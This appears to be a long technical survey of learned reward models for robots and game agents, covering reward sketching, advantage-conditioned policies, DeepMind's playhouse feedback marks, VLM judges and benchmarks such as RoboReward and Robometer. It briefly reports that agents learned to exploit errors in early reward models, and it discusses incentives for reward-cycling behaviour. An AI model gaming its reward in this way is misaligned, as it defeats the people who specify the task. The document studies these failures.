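Some classifiers predict failure before it happens. SAFE, one of the systems Liang and colleagues describe, computes a running failure score from the internal features of the robot's policy and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold calibrated on successful executions. The alarm helps stop a robot before it fails, but engineers have to refit such a monitor for each new policy.

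### Drawing the reward

A success label doesn't show how the robot got there. To get much more information from each video, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind had people draw the reward. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019) describes an interface in which a person moves through a recording and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how far the task has advanced. The person draws in a green band at the top only when the robot has achieved the goal. One annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute.

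Annotators largely agreed on which moments of a video were better than others, but often used different scales. One person's 0.5 might be another's 0.7. The researchers therefore didn't train the reward model to reproduce the curves. They took pairs of frames from the same video and, wherever the curve put one frame above the other by more than 0.2, applied this loss:

loss = max(0, *r*(lower frame) − *r*(higher frame) + 0.1)

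The loss was zero once the model scored the frame that was higher on the curve at least 0.1 above the lower one. A second term, with ten times the weight, pushed the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and the scores of all other frames below 0.7. The model therefore learned from the curve mostly through comparisons between frames of the same video.

The team had stored more than 400 hours of robot recordings, including human demonstrations, attempts at other tasks and random movements. A reward model trained on sketches for a new task could score all of this old data. For stacking a green block on a red one, people made sketches for 1,201 executions, and the agent trained offline on a dataset of about 37,900, without moving the robot.

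On a real robot arm, the final agents lifted a green block in 80% of attempts and stacked it in 60%. With green objects they had never seen, they succeeded in 50% of lifting attempts and 40% of stacking attempts. Each of these tests used only ten starting arrangements. In a larger test of 50 attempts, another agent lifted a cloth 74% of the time.

The learned reward made the old recordings usable, but the results also depended on the recordings themselves and on the learning algorithm. Agents that trained only on recordings of their own task almost always failed, even with the same reward model. Removing just the recordings of random movement cut success at lifting unfamiliar objects from 50% to 20%. With a simpler version of the algorithm, agents lifted the ordinary block only 30% of the time.

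The first reward models also gave high scores to some undesirable behaviour, and the agents learned to exploit this error. Annotators sketched rewards for the executions that showed this behaviour and the researchers retrained the model, typically two or three times per task.

In a separate experiment, the robot practised while a person refined the reward. It learned to insert a USB key with over 80% success within eight hours, using 100 annotated demonstrations and about 65 further sketches.

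Sketching works when a person can tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. Cabi and colleagues note that this would be hard for tasks in which speed matters, or for repetitive movements such as walking, where no moment is closer to completion than another.

### From a success label to an action

RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), the method behind the π∗0.6 robots, again uses a simple success label and trains a network to predict the return. Each step subtracts 1 point and a failure subtracts a large penalty, so the label and the length of the recording are enough to calculate the return from any moment onwards.

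The value function learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the possible returns into 201 bins, gives each bin a probability and takes the average. For an execution that is going well, the resulting value *V* is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. (In practice the researchers rescale it to lie between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others.)

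RECAP then asks how much the robot achieved over the next 50 steps:

advantage = −50 + *V*(50 steps later) − *V*(now)

If the value function predicts 300 more steps now and 230 more after the 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot drops something and the estimate rises to 400, the advantage is −50 − 400 + 300 = −150. As in COACH, a positive number means better than usual. Here "usual" means the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and the estimate comes from recorded outcomes instead of a person's live reaction.

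The next step reduces this number to a word. If the advantage is above a threshold, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" along with its instruction, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, by minimising

loss = −log π(*a* | *o*) − α log π(*a* | *o*, *I*)

where *I* is the added text and α a weight. In practice, the researchers get the effect of both terms by leaving out the text 30% of the time. When the robot goes to work, its input always says "positive", so it produces the kind of action that went with better-than-usual progress. Torne and colleagues' freeform method relies on the same device, with numerical scores in place of one word.

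The threshold determines how selective the policy is. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the data from new executions counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded but was slow, they lowered the share to about 10%.

### What the labels contributed

People judged each execution on several criteria, such as the quality of a fold, and the researchers combined these judgements into one success label. The table compares the finished policies with the same model after training on demonstrations for the task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

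| Task and time limit | Executions for training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 unaided in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on a button-up shirt), 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
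| Assemble a box, 600 seconds | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and labelling |

For three of the four tasks, human operators also took over to correct mistakes, so the gains on laundry and espresso can't be credited to success labels alone. Folding T-shirts and shorts is the clearest test of the labels, because the operators made no corrections and the 50% gain came from labelled practice. They didn't step in partly because the robot had become almost as fast as they were and it was hard to help.

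Even this gain was only partly due to human judgement. Much of it was in speed, and the penalty for each step comes from a clock rather than a person. The person's yes or no was there to stop the robot from saving time by folding badly.

Another experiment is weak evidence for labels alone until someone resolves a discrepancy in how the paper reports it. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 executions, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned to do this without any corrections, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 executions with corrections for the same experiment.

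The paper's July 2026 conference version adds the opposite test, training the policy on demonstrations and corrections but not on the robot's unaided attempts. This policy did worse than the full method at folding T-shirts and shorts. Amin and colleagues report that the relative usefulness of corrections and unaided practice varies by task, and that using both generally works best.

How the policy uses the labels also matters. On T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used the same robot data to train one policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with advantage-weighted regression, an established method that imitates actions more strongly the higher their advantage. Both fell far short of RECAP and barely improved on the policy trained from demonstrations.

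### One recording or two

Someone who judges a single execution has no other execution to compare it with, so the judgement depends on their own standard. Cabi and colleagues' annotators had different standards, and the dog trainers changed theirs according to how the dog had behaved before. If a system trains one network on months of stored feedback like this, the same behaviour may have contradictory scores. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which execution is better. Success labels need written criteria to be as consistent.

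A success label and a comparison each carry at most one bit of information, but the label requires watching only one recording. The label loses this advantage as the agent improves, because the information it carries falls from one bit on average when a robot succeeds half the time to about 0.29 bits when it succeeds 95% of the time. A neat fold and a barely acceptable one also get the same label, while someone comparing them could still choose the neater one. This may partly explain why, in Torne and colleagues' simulated task with two objects, the version of RECAP did far worse than a policy trained on overall preferences, although the two methods also trained their policies differently.

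Single judgements are easier to collect on real robots than comparisons. A comparison is easiest to interpret when both executions start from the same arrangement, because otherwise the judge may favour the robot that was given the less crumpled shirt. Someone therefore has to restore the scene between attempts. A success label or a sketch can be applied to any recording, including one made for another task or, as with the box-assembly data, one from a robot working in a factory. Robots still need the scene reset when they practise, and in the 2026 version of RECAP people still do this by hand.

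## Marking progress within one episode

Resetting the scene makes two attempts comparable only if the task is also the same, and in DeepMind's simulated playhouse it rarely was. One player, the setter, typed requests and questions, and another, the solver, responded. An episode was a five-minute recording of the pair and typically contained three or four requests. The setter might ask for a row of yellow fruit and then the colour of a wardrobe in one episode, and for a book from the living room and a tower in the bedroom in another. With tasks this different, a judge has no good way to say which solver did better.

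Abramson and colleagues, who trained the playhouse agents in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, liken this to comparing an apple with an orange. Language models avoid the problem because they can answer the same prompt twice. Two agents could have started in the same room with the same first request, but once they acted differently, the rest of the conversation would have diverged too.

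Raters watched a recording of an episode and clicked wherever the solver made clear progress or a clear mistake. A positive click meant that the rater preferred the situation after it to the situation before it, and a negative click meant the reverse. Because each click compared two points in the same episode, the rater didn't need a second recording.

### Imitation before judgement

The team had spent two years preparing agents good enough to be worth judging. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues, 2020), it recorded 610,608 short episodes with people playing both roles, and trained the first agents to copy their behaviour.

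Those first agents already had a learned reward, although it did not measure success. A discriminator network learned to tell recordings of people from recordings of agents, and the solver received more reward when the discriminator classified its behaviour as human. Raters judged the best agent, which used this reward and several other additions, successful in 57% of attempts, compared with 20% for plain behavioural cloning. But rewarding resemblance to people does not discourage an agent from copying their clumsiness or lapses of attention.

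The team also trained a network to predict people's success labels, with the idea of eventually using it as a reward. They trained it only on human executions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%) was 82% on new human executions but only 62% on the best agent's. Its estimates of each agent's overall success rate were much better, presumably because many of its errors on single executions cancelled out. Reinforcement learning scores executions one at a time, so a usable reward model would need judgements of agents' executions as well as people's.

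*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) moved the experiments to a simulated house with several rooms and introduced an agent called MIA. MIA learned without any reward and succeeded in just over 70% of live interactions, about three-quarters of the human rate. The paper also shows how fragile programmed scoring is, since correcting the program that scored counting tasks could change the same agent's score by up to 30%. MIA became the starting point for the 2022 study.

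### From marks to comparisons

Abramson and colleagues told raters to place a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or did something that brought it closer to completion, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did anything irrelevant to the instruction. If the setter had asked the solver to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the solver would earn a positive mark each for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf, and a negative mark for wandering into another room or knocking things over. Raters also marked everything the solver said. The question "The white or the red one?" counted as progress if the setter had asked for a ball and there were two.

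The reward model assigns a utility *U*(*t*) to everything that has happened in the episode up to moment *t*, including both images and dialogue. Training takes two moments from the same episode, an earlier one *t*₁ and a later one *t*₂, and looks at the marks between them:

- only positive marks: loss = −log σ(*U*(*t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁))
- only negative marks: loss = −log σ(*U*(*t*₁) − *U*(*t*₂))
- no marks: loss = *C* · (*U*(*t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁))²

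Training skips any pair with both kinds of mark in between. The first two lines are the Bradley–Terry loss with two moments in place of two executions, and the researchers call the result an inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. The third line keeps the utility from drifting while nothing of note happens, and the constant *C* sets its weight. (The pseudocode in the study's appendix has this form. The equation in the main text omits the minus sign and reverses the order of the utilities.)

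Suppose the setter asks for a cup, and the solver picks it up, drops it, then retrieves it and sets it down in the right place. A trained model might produce these numbers:

| Moment | What has just happened | Mark | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The setter makes the request | none | 0.2 | |
| 1 | The solver picks up the cup | positive | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| 2 | The solver drops it | negative | 0.4 | −0.6 |
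| 3 | The solver sets it down beside the setter | positive | 2.1 | +1.7 |

The loss is 0.37 for moments 0 and 1, 0.44 for moments 1 and 2, and 0.17 for moments 2 and 3. The other three pairs have both positive and negative marks between their moments, so training skips those pairs. This episode therefore doesn't determine whether a dropped cup is better or worse than an untouched one. The model has to learn that from other episodes, helped by the similarity between the two scenes.

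Reward sketching, described in the previous section, also turned one video into comparisons between its own moments, but it required people to draw a curve over the whole recording. Here, raters click only where something important happens. A click resembles the praise that trainers gave the virtual dog, but the algorithm here uses only the direction of the change, so it doesn't matter whether the rater thinks "good" is worth 1 point or 10.

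However, a mark doesn't record how much progress was made, so picking up the cup and finishing the task earn one click each. As with comparisons between executions, a large gap in utility may reflect how consistent the raters were rather than how important the event was. The method also relies on raters recognising progress when it happens, and short-sighted judgement can make them miss it.

### Rewarding the change in utility

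During reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the change in utility:

*r*(*t*) = *U*(*t* + 1) − *U*(*t*)

In the example, the three rewards add up to 0.8 − 0.6 + 1.7 = 1.9. This equals the final utility minus the first, 2.1 − 0.2, because the utilities in between cancel. Without discounting, an agent can raise its total only by ending the episode in a better situation.

This removes the incentive that kept the virtual dog stepping back and forth. If an agent holding the cup at utility 1.0 drops it, it loses 0.6. If it picks the cup up again and the utility returns to 1.0, it gains 0.6, for a total of zero. The utility must return to the same value for this to work, but the network receives the whole history of the episode, so a badly trained one could give each new lift a higher utility than the last and bring the incentive back. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined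 also cancels.

In practice the researchers discounted each reward by 4% for every step of delay, so gains and losses cancelled only approximately. For an agent holding the cup, dropping it and picking it up one step later is worth −0.6 + 0.96 × 0.6, a small loss. An agent that starts with the cup on the floor and alternates between lifting and dropping it forever earns about 0.31 in discounted reward, compared with 0.6 if it lifts the cup and keeps holding it. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to reach a good situation quickly and stay in it.

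Discounting also makes rewards for partial progress more valuable. With a 4% discount per step, a reward 17 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and at MIA's rate of 3.75 decisions a second, 17 steps would take under five seconds. A single reward at the end of a one-minute task would have had almost no influence on how the agent began, but a reward for picking up the right object comes early enough to affect those first actions.

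### Five million marks

The raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 for each five-minute recording. These episodes total roughly three and a half years of footage, from a project that collected more than 25 years of interaction. Most episodes had only one rater, and the average was 1.2, so the data allows little direct comparison between raters.

There were three kinds of recordings. In the first, a person played the solver, which provided long stretches of good behaviour. In the second, the imitation-trained agent played the solver. In the third, a second person watched the agent, took over its avatar when it was clearly failing, completed the task and handed back control. These episodes often contained a mistake followed closely by its correction, which is ideal for a model that learns by comparing earlier and later moments.

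Even five million marks provide limited training data for a network that has to interpret video and language, so the researchers gave the reward model more to learn from. They initialized it with the weights of the imitation-trained agent. Besides training it on the marks, they trained it to predict what a human solver would do next and to tell whether images and text came from the same episode. They weighted the three objectives equally.

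The researchers also created artificial failures for training. With a probability of one in three, they replaced either the setter's instruction in an episode with one from another episode or the solver's words with somebody else's. If the new instruction asks for the number of candles, a solver that puts a duck on a shelf is almost certainly doing the wrong thing. Without such examples, a reward model might learn to favour any confident handling of an object, whatever the request. The trained model responded to language. When the researchers replaced a correct answer in a recording with wrong ones, the reward became negative, and it was lower for incoherent answers than for plausible ones.

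Abramson and colleagues tried a more direct alternative, in which the model predicted the marks themselves. At each step it estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, sampled one of the three from those probabilities, and gave the agent a reward of +1, −1 or 0. In preliminary experiments this improved on imitation but did significantly worse than the inter-temporal model, perhaps partly because it is hard to predict the exact instant when a rater will click, while a comparison only requires the click to fall somewhere between two moments.

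### Practising with a recorded instructor

The agent still needed a setter to give it instructions while it practised, but live setters were too slow for reinforcement learning. The researchers instead used "setter replay", in which the simulator restored the house to its state at the start of a recorded episode, then repeated the human setter's movements and words step by step while the agent acted freely. The reward model scored the result.

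Because a recording can't respond, an agent that asks which ball the setter means gets no answer, so it can't learn much about conversation. The agent also meets only requests that somebody has already made. In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the recordings with a second agent, trained by imitation to invent instructions. Solvers that practised with it did as well as those that used setter replay in live interactions and on easier recorded scenarios, but worse on difficult ones.

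Throughout reinforcement learning, the agent continued to train on human demonstrations, and a penalty kept its decisions about when to speak close to those of the original agent. This combined training steadily raised the agent's score from the reward model. The score was similar on episodes it had not practised on, which shows that it hadn't simply memorised its training requests.

### Scripted tasks and standard scenarios

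The quickest independent check used six scripted tasks in which a program gave the agent an instruction, such as putting one named object next to another, and detected the result. The agent never received these programmed scores as rewards. On the positioning task, imitation stopped helping after about 700,000 training updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate on that task and improved the agent's performance on all six.

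Performance on scripted tasks is a poor predictor of how people will rate an agent, so the team also used the Standardised Test Suite, a method from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022). The suite replays a recorded episode up to a chosen moment, for example just after the setter has said "take the ball from the shelf". The agent then takes control, and raters later watch its attempt and label it a success or a failure. Every agent faces the same situations, and watching a recording takes much less time than interacting with an agent live.

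The team ranked a range of agents using both the suite and live tests to see whether the suite was a fair substitute. Its rank correlation with live tests was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.46 for how well an agent predicted human actions. The suite needed less than a sixth of the human hours that live tests did. But it works only where a computer can restore an exact earlier state, and the setter stands still once the agent takes over, so the suite can't test a real exchange.

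For the 2022 study, the researchers collected 162 new scenarios from sessions in which they had told setters to challenge the agent, and gave each agent ten attempts at each scenario. The instructions were as untidy as real speech, such as "Bring me 2 water swimming objects" and "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room". Raters scored the agent trained on marks significantly higher than the one trained by imitation alone, and it finished its successful attempts sooner. The agent trained on programmed rewards, described in the first section, did poorly on this same test.

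A 71-million-parameter agent with extra training on marks beat a 165-million-parameter agent trained only by imitation. In a separate study, the researchers compared agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. Reinforcement learning helped at every size, and larger agents did better. But the researchers enlarged the policy and the reward model together, so the results don't show how much of the larger agents' improvement came from a better reward model.

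### Live interaction

In the most direct test, people interacted with the agent in the house for five minutes at a time. They gave it instructions, asked it questions and said after each one whether it had succeeded. The agent trained on marks succeeded 89% of the time. This was 93% of the human rate according to the study's text, but 92% according to its chart caption and DeepMind's announcement, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time.

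The live tests probably understated the advantage of training on marks. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that setters tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. If they did so in 2022, the imitation-trained agent had an easier test.

The gains were clearly larger for movement than for answering questions. The researchers don't identify a cause, but there are several plausible ones. A question usually ends with a single answer, so there is less partial progress to mark. An agent can also guess some answers. In the earlier evaluation work, a version of MIA with no vision did reasonably well on questions, though it failed almost completely at following instructions. Training also weighted updates to the agent's language only a fifth as heavily as updates to its movement.

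The study doesn't show whether marks were the best use of the raters' time, because it has no comparison in which the same people spent the same hours recording more demonstrations. More demonstrations might also have helped, since the 2021 experiments found that MIA improved with more of them and could learn to clear a surface from about one hour of them. Imitation did level off on the positioning task, but that was with more training on the same data.

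### Towers

The researchers also ran the whole loop twice on one kind of request, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation-trained agent, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent, added them to the earlier data, and retrained both networks.

The imitation-trained agent built the requested tower 28% of the time. This rose to 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for people. The second round more than doubled the amount of data and added examples of the improved agent's own behaviour. No version was trained with 66,000 more episodes of the original agent instead, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

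Passing the human score is less impressive than it sounds, because it only means beating an average participant who has to stack virtual objects with a mouse and keyboard before time runs out. On the original test suite, average participants scored about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. When the team examined 100 human attempts that raters had labelled failures, it found 25 in which the player had not tried at all and 41 in which the judgement was at fault, for example because the rater was too strict. Still, the agent became more reliable than the average player, and an agent that only copies people has no obvious way to become more reliable than the people it copies.

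### From marks to prompted judges

The playhouse team had hoped to automate its raters, and the next step towards that used success labels instead of marks. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 546,887 playhouse recordings that people had labelled. The model answered questions about eight-frame clips, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" It judged success on unfamiliar instructions more accurately than a detector built specially for the playhouse. Flamingo had already learned much of the connection between words and images from other sources, whereas the 2022 reward model had learned it largely from playhouse data.

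DeepMind went further with its later game-playing agent and hardly trained the judge at all. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that plays commercial video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent first learns by imitation, as the playhouse agents did, and the playhouse is one of its training environments. Its main stage of reinforcement learning uses tasks whose outcome a program can verify. People suggested most of these tasks, but the reward did not come from people judging the agent's attempts.

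In games without such checks, SIMA 2 can learn from a reward that another model generates. One copy of Gemini proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and a separate copy scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. It follows a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. Human judgement enters through the rubric's wording, which the researchers adjusted until the scores agreed with people's preferences. This took only a small set of paired recordings, whereas the playhouse reward model needed millions of marks.

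The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players. Those scores came from the same Gemini judge that had supplied the reward, so they are weak evidence of improvement by human standards. The same is true of the gains the team reports in photorealistic, interactive worlds generated by the Genie 3 model.

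In a better test, the researchers gave the agent instructions by hand and watched how far it advanced through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. After training with Gemini's scores, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

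## General-purpose reward models for robots

The Gemini model that judged SIMA 2 scored attempts at many different tasks against a single rubric. Robot reward models used to cover one task each. For reward sketching, annotators had to draw new curves for each new task. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, replaced the human annotator with a VLM that picked the better of two images, but the VLM's choices still trained a reward model for only one task.

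Since then, researchers have moved towards training one reward model for many tasks. The model receives a video and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and returns a judgement. The user can change the task by changing the instruction. Liang and colleagues survey 114 methods for judging robots with pretrained vision and language models, including some older ones.

### What the number means

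The outputs of these models measure different things, although developers call them all rewards. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it, unbroken, to the floor. A success classifier estimates whether the task is done, so its output should fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A progress score measures how far along the robot is, so it should drop back towards its starting value. A utility learned from comparisons only ranks executions, so it should be lower for this execution than for one in which the cup stayed on the shelf.

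RECAP's value function estimates the expected return, which may hardly change when a cup falls if the robot is good at picking up cups. Some models instead predict the seconds remaining, so they score a slow robot worse than a fast one in the same situation.

Confusing these numbers can make a robot fail at its task. For example, a robot that stopped whenever its expected return was high might leave the cup on the floor.

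### Where people still judge

RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several institutions test robot policies, is the richest source of human judgement for these models. An evaluator writes an instruction, and the system runs two or more policies on the same robot from similar starting positions without revealing which policy is which. The evaluator scores each run from 0 to 100, says which of two runs is better and writes a short explanation. The data includes natural failures and a person's opinion of them, but it covers only one type of robot arm.

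Other projects need less input from people. Liang and colleagues describe SARM, whose annotators label the stages of long tasks, and Robo-Dopamine, whose annotators mark key moments in synchronised camera views. Annotators for a third system, ARM, decide whether each stretch of video shows progress, a setback or neither. RoboMIND provides about 5,000 examples of failures by human operators, with the cause of each.

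These collections are small compared with the archives of robot demonstrations, which contain about a million recordings, almost all of them successes. Most training labels for general-purpose reward models therefore come from rules or from other models.

| Label | How researchers make it | What it teaches | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Score frame *t* of a *T*-frame demonstration as *t*/*T* | Later means closer to completion | A robot that wipes a table without removing the stain still gains credit every second |
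| Rewound video | Play part of a success backwards and lower its score | Undoing progress costs credit | Real setbacks run forwards: a dropped cup falls, whereas a rewound one travels neatly back in the gripper |
| Clipped video | Cut a success short and give it a lower grade | Unfinished work earns partial credit | Most failed robots don't simply stop halfway through a perfect attempt |
| Swapped instruction | Pair a success with a different request | Behaviour has to match the request | Real mistakes are often subtler, such as the right cup on the wrong shelf |
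| VLM preference | Ask a VLM which of two images is better | Whatever the VLM favours | The reward model inherits the VLM's errors, and a related VLM may share them |

ReWiND, a reward model from 2025, combines the first two. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write its loss as

loss = Σ [(*r*(*t*) − *t*/*T*)² + *r*⁻(*t*)²]

where *r*(*t*) is the score for frame *t* of a demonstration and *r*⁻(*t*) is the score for the same frame of an artificial failure. Training pushes the first towards the clock and the second towards zero. No person has judged either video, beyond deciding that the original demonstration was worth keeping.

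### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a model that grades a robot's finished attempt at a task from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and a 5 means it met them all. The researchers chose grades after an experiment on three simulated tasks, in which policies learned considerably faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success label. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

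They assembled the data in four steps:

1. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million recordings from 22 types of robot, and gave each one a 5.
2. They swapped the instructions. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned requests that the same video would fail to satisfy to different degrees. A second language model wrote one request for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checked the results. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot would be a partial success at putting the pepper on the shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot.
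3. They clipped successful videos at early, middle and late points, and GPT-5 mini checked those grades too.
4. They added RoboArena's executions, converting the human scores to the five-point scale.

People had scored about one in six of the 45,072 training examples, namely the 7,337 from RoboArena. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on the whole set.

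For the test set, one person checked each example. The researchers discarded the rejected examples and sampled 2,831 of the rest. The checker saw the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it before deciding. This is weaker than independent grading, because people may accept a plausible grade that they wouldn't have given themselves.

The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's grade and the one in the test set.

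| Model | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B before fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Surprisingly, GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5. GPT-5 mini had helped to make and check the labels, which may explain part of its advantage. This is probably not the full explanation, since it also did better on RoboArena, where people supplied the scores.

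The overall column is also a poor measure of how well the model handles real failures. It averages 23 datasets equally, so RoboArena, the one dataset of real failures, counts for one twenty-third of the result despite supplying over a third of the test examples. Most of the other failures are swapped instructions and clipped videos, the same kinds that the model trained on. When Lee and colleagues removed all these artificial failures from the 4B model's training data, its overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena went from 0.81 to 0.80. The artificial failures therefore helped greatly with other artificial failures but made no visible difference on RoboArena. They may still help with real failures on other robots, which the benchmark barely covers.

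Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not seen. The human judge gave success labels, and the two models output grades. Each result is the success rate over 20 attempts.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

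With so few attempts, the ten-point gap on the drawer task could be chance. The gap on the monkey task is larger, but that is only one task. A person would have caught Gemini's mistakes at once. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped off the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and its description of the video had the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. It gave a 2 to an attempt in which the drawer opened.

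### Robometer

RoboReward can learn from a failed execution only if a person or model has graded it. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted to use ungraded failures. It is hard to put a number on how far a robot got before it dropped a cup, but the attempt was clearly worse than a successful one.

Their dataset contains just over a million examples from 21 types of robot and from people. RoboArena's human scores cover under 2% of it. For another part, a VLM supervised robots and labelled the recordings. The team discarded 45% of those recordings after a second VLM found wrong labels or impossible tasks.

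Robometer, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, reads either one video or two. For the first video it returns a progress score and a success probability at every frame. If there is a second video, it also returns the probability that the first is the better execution. The training loss has a part for each output:

loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

For a demonstration, the progress target at frame *t* is again *t*/*T*. As in RECAP's value function, the score is an average over bins; Robometer uses ten. The success target is 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards. Because operators often keep recording after finishing, the researchers watched ten videos from each source and estimated where the task usually ended. This took about two minutes per source and was one of the few steps in which a person looked at the videos specifically for Robometer.

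The preference loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the better video. There are three kinds of pairs:

- two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, where a success beats a failure or a higher RoboArena score beats a lower one
- videos of two different tasks with one instruction, where the matching video wins and the other gets zero progress throughout
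- a demonstration played forwards and a version with part of it rewound

A failed attempt with no progress score contributes only to the preference loss, so nobody has to make one up. Robometer also receives the same number of frames from each video, so it can't use video length as a clue.

Robometer processes the two videos together, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives each video a separate utility and takes the difference. Substituting the Bradley–Terry loss lowered Robometer's ranking score from 0.64 to 0.33. The ranking score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, with ties counting as neither. Guessing would score about 0, and a score of 0.64 without ties would mean 82% of pairs were in the right order.

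The team tested Robometer on recordings from three universities that were absent from its training data. (The paper gives the size of this test set as both 571 and 976.) The two metrics were Kendall's τ and value-order correlation, which measures how consistently the scores rise over the course of a successful video.

| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
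| Robometer, progress and success losses only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons but no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, complete | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Training on comparisons and real failures doubled Robometer's ranking score, and in its developers' own robot tests, policies learned more from Robometer than from RoboReward. Value-order correlation hardly changed, and the version that ranked executions worst scored nearly as well on it as the finished model.

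### The clock's perfect score

Value-order correlation is popular because it needs no human labels. Researchers take a successful video and calculate the correlation between the model's score at each frame and the time of that frame:

value-order correlation = corr(score(*t*), *t*)

A model that ignores the video's content and returns only the fraction of time elapsed, *t*/*T*, gets a correlation of exactly 1 because its score rises linearly with time. Liang and colleagues included this baseline in their tests, and its score of 1.000 was higher than that of every real model.

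If judges are scored by how closely their progress estimates correlate with elapsed time, an accurate judge can score lower than one that reports only the elapsed time. Suppose a robot fumbles with a cup before setting it down, so that its true progress at five equally spaced moments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. A judge who reported exactly those numbers would have a correlation of about 0.83, while one who reported the elapsed time would have a correlation of 1.

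The clock fails other tests. It gives every finished execution the same score, so it ranks them all as tied and its Kendall's τ is 0. Its score never falls, so it cannot detect setbacks. A high value-order correlation is especially weak evidence for models trained on elapsed time, because it mostly measures how well they reproduce their training labels.

### Agreement with human rankings

Tian and colleagues instead used human judgements as the standard. They took sets of RoboArena executions in which several policies had attempted the same task, and ranked the executions by the evaluators' scores. They then checked how often three reward models ordered a pair of executions the same way. The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which prompts a general-purpose VLM (here GPT-5) to estimate progress.

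The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to between 60% and about 65% for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

Many of the errors were scores that were too high. In a separate recording, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. In another, nuts spilled beside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

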